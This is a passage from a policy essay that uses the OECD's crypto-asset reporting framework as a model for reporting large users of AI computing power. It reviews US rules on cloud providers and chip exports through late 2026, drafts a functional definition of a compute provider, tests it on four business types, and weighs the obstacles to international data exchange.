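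*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) went further, proposing that providers be required to refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they hadn't verified, and that regulators inspect the providers' logs. This is closer to a licensing system than to CARF, under which tax authorities don't approve trades.

### What the US government has required

The United States came closest to routine reporting under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, it called for cloud providers to identify foreign customers and tell the government when those customers trained highly capable models. The reports would have gone only to the US government.

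On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry this out. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use* explains that the rule would have applied to US cloud providers and their foreign resellers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Two months later the rule was still a proposal, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an online collection of AI policies, and there is no sign that the department has finalized it since.

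*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless concludes from the order that reporting by cloud providers is feasible but untested against evasion. This seems generous, because if the customer rule never took effect, the order shows only that officials could draft such a duty, which doesn't establish that providers could carry it out.

Since 2025 the US government has concentrated on keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies:

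- In May 2025 it warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply a cloud provider they knew would train models for customers based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*.
- In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, set conditions for certain chip exports to China. One was that the recipient screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access.
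- In the same month, the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would give the Commerce Department power over remote access to controlled chips. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* listed it as awaiting a vote in the Senate.
- In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

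The strongest measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It narrows the Commerce Department's position, held since 2009, that renting out computing power is not an export (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

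Data centres have to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A data centre that takes on such a customer after receiving the chips also needs a licence. Data centres already serving such a customer above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions.

The November rule requires compute providers to take the first of the four steps, but for a narrower purpose. A data centre checks whether a customer belongs to a prohibited group and applies for a licence if it does. The rule doesn't create a yearly file on all large customers or a procedure for sharing one with other governments.

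Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the law in one respect. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites a report in The Information that Nvidia wants the names of cloud companies' customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment.

### A draft definition

CARF defines a reporting provider by the service it performs, and a compute version could do the same:

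> A reporting compute provider is an individual or entity that, as a business, lets customers use AI accelerators to train or run models that the customers choose. It may own the accelerators, resell the use of someone else's, or operate a platform that allocates them, to the extent that it controls or sufficiently influences the platform. An entity that uses accelerators that it or a related company owns counts as both provider and customer.

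The phrase "of the customers' choice" follows Heim and colleagues, who include flexible access to hardware but exclude services that offer a ready-made model. A company that runs a chatbot on rented chips is therefore a customer of a compute provider, but someone who asks the chatbot for a recipe is not.

The definition has no minimum size for providers. A student who rents out a single accelerator would count as a provider, but would have nothing to report, because the reporting threshold applies to customers and none of the student's customers would reach it.

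The right reporting threshold depends on how easily customers can split their work among providers. Governments have mostly settled on 10^26 operations as the point at which a model needs extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Suppose a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations and divides the work equally among three providers. Each supplies 4 × 10^25, so none would report at a threshold of 10^26. At a threshold of 10^25, all three would report, and the developer would need at least 12 providers to avoid being reported.

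The threshold should also apply to any 12 consecutive months. If it applied to calendar years, a developer could train from October to March, split the work evenly between the two years, and stay under the threshold in both.

### Testing the definition on four businesses

#### A large cloud company

A cloud company rents 20,000 accelerators to one developer for 90 days. It clearly meets the definition, so the remaining task is to calculate the total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula, which it takes from Heim and colleagues:

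operations = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that, the total over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) is:

10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million × 20,000 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25

This total is above 10^25, so the company reports the developer. The company knows three of the four numbers from the customer's bill. Utilisation is harder to determine, because customers pay for a chip by the hour whether or not they keep it busy. If utilisation were actually 30%, the total would be about 4.7 × 10^25. A standard utilisation rate would make reports from different companies comparable but somewhat less accurate.

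#### A reseller

If a reseller leases 10,000 accelerators from a cloud company and rents them to 50 customers, both businesses are providers under the draft, like a crypto broker and the platform to which it sends orders. But the cloud company may know only the reseller's name, not the names of the reseller's customers.

The reseller should normally report the 50 customers, since it deals with them. But if it has no link to a participating country, nobody would report them. Offshore platforms can exploit the same gap under DAC8. The cloud company should therefore be allowed to treat the reseller as its only customer if the reseller reports in a partner jurisdiction. Otherwise the cloud company would have to collect the customers' names itself or refuse the business. Egan and Heim likewise wanted providers to look into anyone to whom a customer sublets computing power, and the 2024 proposal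 covered foreign resellers directly.

A landlord who supplies only a building, electricity and cooling for other companies' servers is not a provider under the draft, just as a shop that rents out floor space for a crypto cash machine is not one under CARF. However, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that under US export law such landlords may be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users in their buildings, even if these come through a subtenant.

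#### A laboratory with its own data centre

CARF exempts companies that trade purely for themselves. This does little harm with crypto-assets, because such a company usually trades on an exchange, which reports it. If rules for computing power copied CARF's definition word for word, they would also exempt an AI laboratory that trains models only on its own chips, because it has no customers for its computing power. If the laboratory also owns its data centre, nobody else can report it.

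The draft treats the laboratory as its own customer because exempting in-house use would leave out some of the largest users of computing power in the world and give others a reason to buy chips instead of renting them. Egan and Heim raised the possibility of covering in-house use, and Heim and colleagues argued that a developer shouldn't be able to avoid coverage by calling its use internal.

But a laboratory that reports on itself has the same reason to leave things out as a taxpayer filing her own return. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing compute threshold came with an independent technical check on what companies reported. An authority would need other evidence, such as chipmakers' sales records, electricity use or inspections.

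#### A marketplace that pools chips

A marketplace lets 300 small owners rent out 20 accelerators each, and a developer hires all 6,000 for 120 days. At the speed and utilisation used above, they perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, well over the reporting threshold, but each owner supplies fewer than 10^23 of them.

Only the marketplace can see the developer's total use. If it assigns the work and collects the payment, it controls the platform and has to report. If it only displays offers and leaves the parties to deal with each other directly, it resembles a bulletin board, and the developer's use would go unreported. Software that assigned the work automatically, under nobody's control, would raise the same difficulty as a decentralised crypto exchange.

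For now, the distance between the chips limits the damage. Egan and Heim point out that developers prefer large clusters with fast connections between the chips. Chips scattered across 300 sites would probably achieve much less than 40% of their peak speed on a large training run. Better methods for distributed training would make this kind of marketplace a more serious gap.

### What carries over from CARF

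A definition based on function works tolerably well in all four cases, though it needs the extra sentence on in-house use. The industry's labels would be a poor substitute, because a "neocloud", a "hosting partner" and a laboratory that rents out spare capacity can all provide the same service.

An agreement on computing power could also use CARF's ranking of links between a provider and a country, but in a different order. Suppose a company that is tax resident in Singapore owns a data centre in Malaysia. Under CARF's ranking, Singapore would receive the reports unless the data centre counted as a branch. For computing power, Malaysia is often the better choice, because its officials can visit the building and count the chips. The agreement could put the location of the hardware first and use tax residence and other company links only for businesses without hardware, such as resellers.

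Physical hardware makes an offshore compute provider easier to find than an offshore crypto website. A large AI data centre needs land and a lot of electricity. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that only 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide have enough power for a large training run. But finding a data centre doesn't give other countries legal power over it if its own government stays out of the agreement.

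Countries could also join in stages, as they have with CARF. The order in which they joined would matter more than how many joined, because a handful of countries host most of the relevant data centres.

The OECD created CARF alongside the CRS instead of rewriting the rules for banks, and let businesses reuse their existing checks. Compute reporting could take a similar approach. Egan and Heim suggested light identity checks for all cloud customers and fuller checks for those above the threshold. In the United States, data centres could reuse the ownership checks they make under the November rule.

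### What CARF had that compute lacks

#### A treaty

The tax convention behind CARF's exchange agreement was in wide use years before anyone drafted the framework. In Jersey, for example, it has applied since 2015, according to the States Assembly. The OECD's *Ensuring the Effective Implementation of the AEOI Standard* reports that the overwhelming majority of automatic exchanges for bank accounts run under this convention. The convention covers tax information, so an AI authority couldn't use it to send a list of developers abroad. Governments would have to negotiate a new treaty or a large set of bilateral agreements, including rules on who could see the data and how they could use it.

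#### Identity checks

CARF could build on the FATF's identity checks, but no comparable international standard exists for cloud computing. The ownership checks in the November rule are a start, but they are meant to find companies from particular countries.

Privacy law may be an obstacle. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a 2024 objection by a US think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, that identity checks by cloud providers would conflict with privacy rules. Careful legislation could probably resolve this conflict, since an EU directive requires crypto exchanges to collect similar information. CARF also limits disclosure by putting totals instead of wallet addresses in the yearly file. A compute report could likewise give a customer's total use and leave out its code and data.

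#### A unit

A tax authority wants to know how much money someone made, and exchanges can report that in official currency. Regulators of computing power, by contrast, have used at least three measures. The table applies each measure to the same chip as before, which performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

| Threshold | What it measures | How many chips reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, the usual threshold for scrutiny of a model | Total work done | Depends on time: 20,000 chips need about 145 days at 40% utilisation |
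| 10^20 operations a second, in Executive Order 14110 | Speed of one cluster | 100,000 |
| 12 million points of "total processing performance", in the November 2026 rule | Speed of the chips supplied, weighted by the size of the numbers they work with | 750 |

The 750 chips in the last row would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The thresholds were written for different purposes and don't have to match, but a country that reported under one couldn't easily exchange data with a country that used another.

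The choice of measure also affects what counts as large. Many chips perform about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer could double its reported total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The weighting in the November rule corrects for this, but the rule measures the capacity a customer can use, not how long the customer uses it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that companies consider commenting to the government on the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres before comments close in January 2027.

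Even an exact count of operations wouldn't show what the customer made. Egan and Heim note that developers may use two to four times as much computing power as the final training run needs, because they also run experiments. A reported total of 3 × 10^26 operations could therefore belong to a model that took between 0.75 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26, which could be below or above the usual threshold. Algorithms also improve, so developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Unlike a dollar of capital gain, a given number of operations can therefore become more dangerous over time.

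The total may also combine training with inference (running a finished model). Heim and colleagues think providers could often tell the two apart from technical data, such as how a customer uses the chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that identity checks are harder for inference because training usually involves a few customers with long contracts, while inference can involve huge numbers of small, automated requests.

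#### A country with a claim to the data

When a Japanese resident trades on a British exchange, Japan has an obvious claim to the report because it may be owed tax. Britain gives up little by sending it and receives reports on its own residents in return.

It is less obvious which country should receive reports on computing power than reports on crypto-assets. If a Brazilian developer trains a model in Norway, Brazil may want to regulate the developer. But if the model could help someone attack computer systems or make a weapon, every other country has an interest in it too, and Brazil's government may prefer that other governments not know about it.

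Domestic customers are an even larger problem. Under CARF, a country doesn't share data on its own residents with others. A system for computing power that copied this rule would exclude an American laboratory that trains in an American data centre, which may be exactly what the other parties to an AI agreement want to know about. To include it, the United States would have to tell foreign governments, perhaps including rivals, how much computing power its leading companies use.

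### How far the precedent goes

The best argument for using CARF as a model is that it shows how to detect workloads split between compute providers without the providers sharing customer information with each other. Egan and Heim wanted providers to share information so that they could spot a customer buying from several of them, but warned that US antitrust law might restrict this between competitors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also says such sharing is likely to be necessary. Under CARF, each crypto exchange sends its customers' totals to a tax authority, which can add them up using each customer's taxpayer number. An AI authority could do the same with a company's registration number, and it would handle far fewer reports because few customers use 10^25 operations in a year.

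The small number of customers should also keep costs down. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, but those institutions had to check ordinary people. A developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on computing power already negotiates a contract with the provider's sales staff.

Governments might also have more influence over reluctant countries than the Global Forum has. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter limits on chips on countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. US controls continue to apply to a chip after its sale, as Greenberg Traurig notes. However, only the US government has this influence, and it will weaken if other countries learn to make comparable chips.

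A tax system can succeed even if it misses a lot. Denmark was better off after its subpoenas, although most crypto gains still went undeclared. But an AI agreement that missed most of the largest training runs would fail, because a single undeclared model might be the one that mattered. Developers can also copy a finished model in minutes. If its creators publish it, anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *Beyond Training* cites an argument that capable open models make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

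CARF is also slow, since each report arrives the year after the trades. A tax authority can tolerate the delay because it can collect the money later with interest. In the example above, 20,000 chips that start running on 1 January pass 10^26 operations in late May. A report the following year could help an investigation, but it couldn't stop the training. Egan and Heim's warnings at 50% and 80% of that total would reach the provider in mid-March and late April, and the provider could pass them on at once.

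The precedent therefore supports national reporting much more strongly than international exchange. A government could adopt the functional definition and collect frequent totals under its own law, without a treaty. Exchange could begin between countries that trust each other and want the same information. For example, Britain could send Japan reports on Japanese developers that rent chips in Britain. Governments would need a different kind of agreement to exchange reports on their own laboratories, probably closer to an arms control treaty than a tax agreement, with inspections to check what each government declared.
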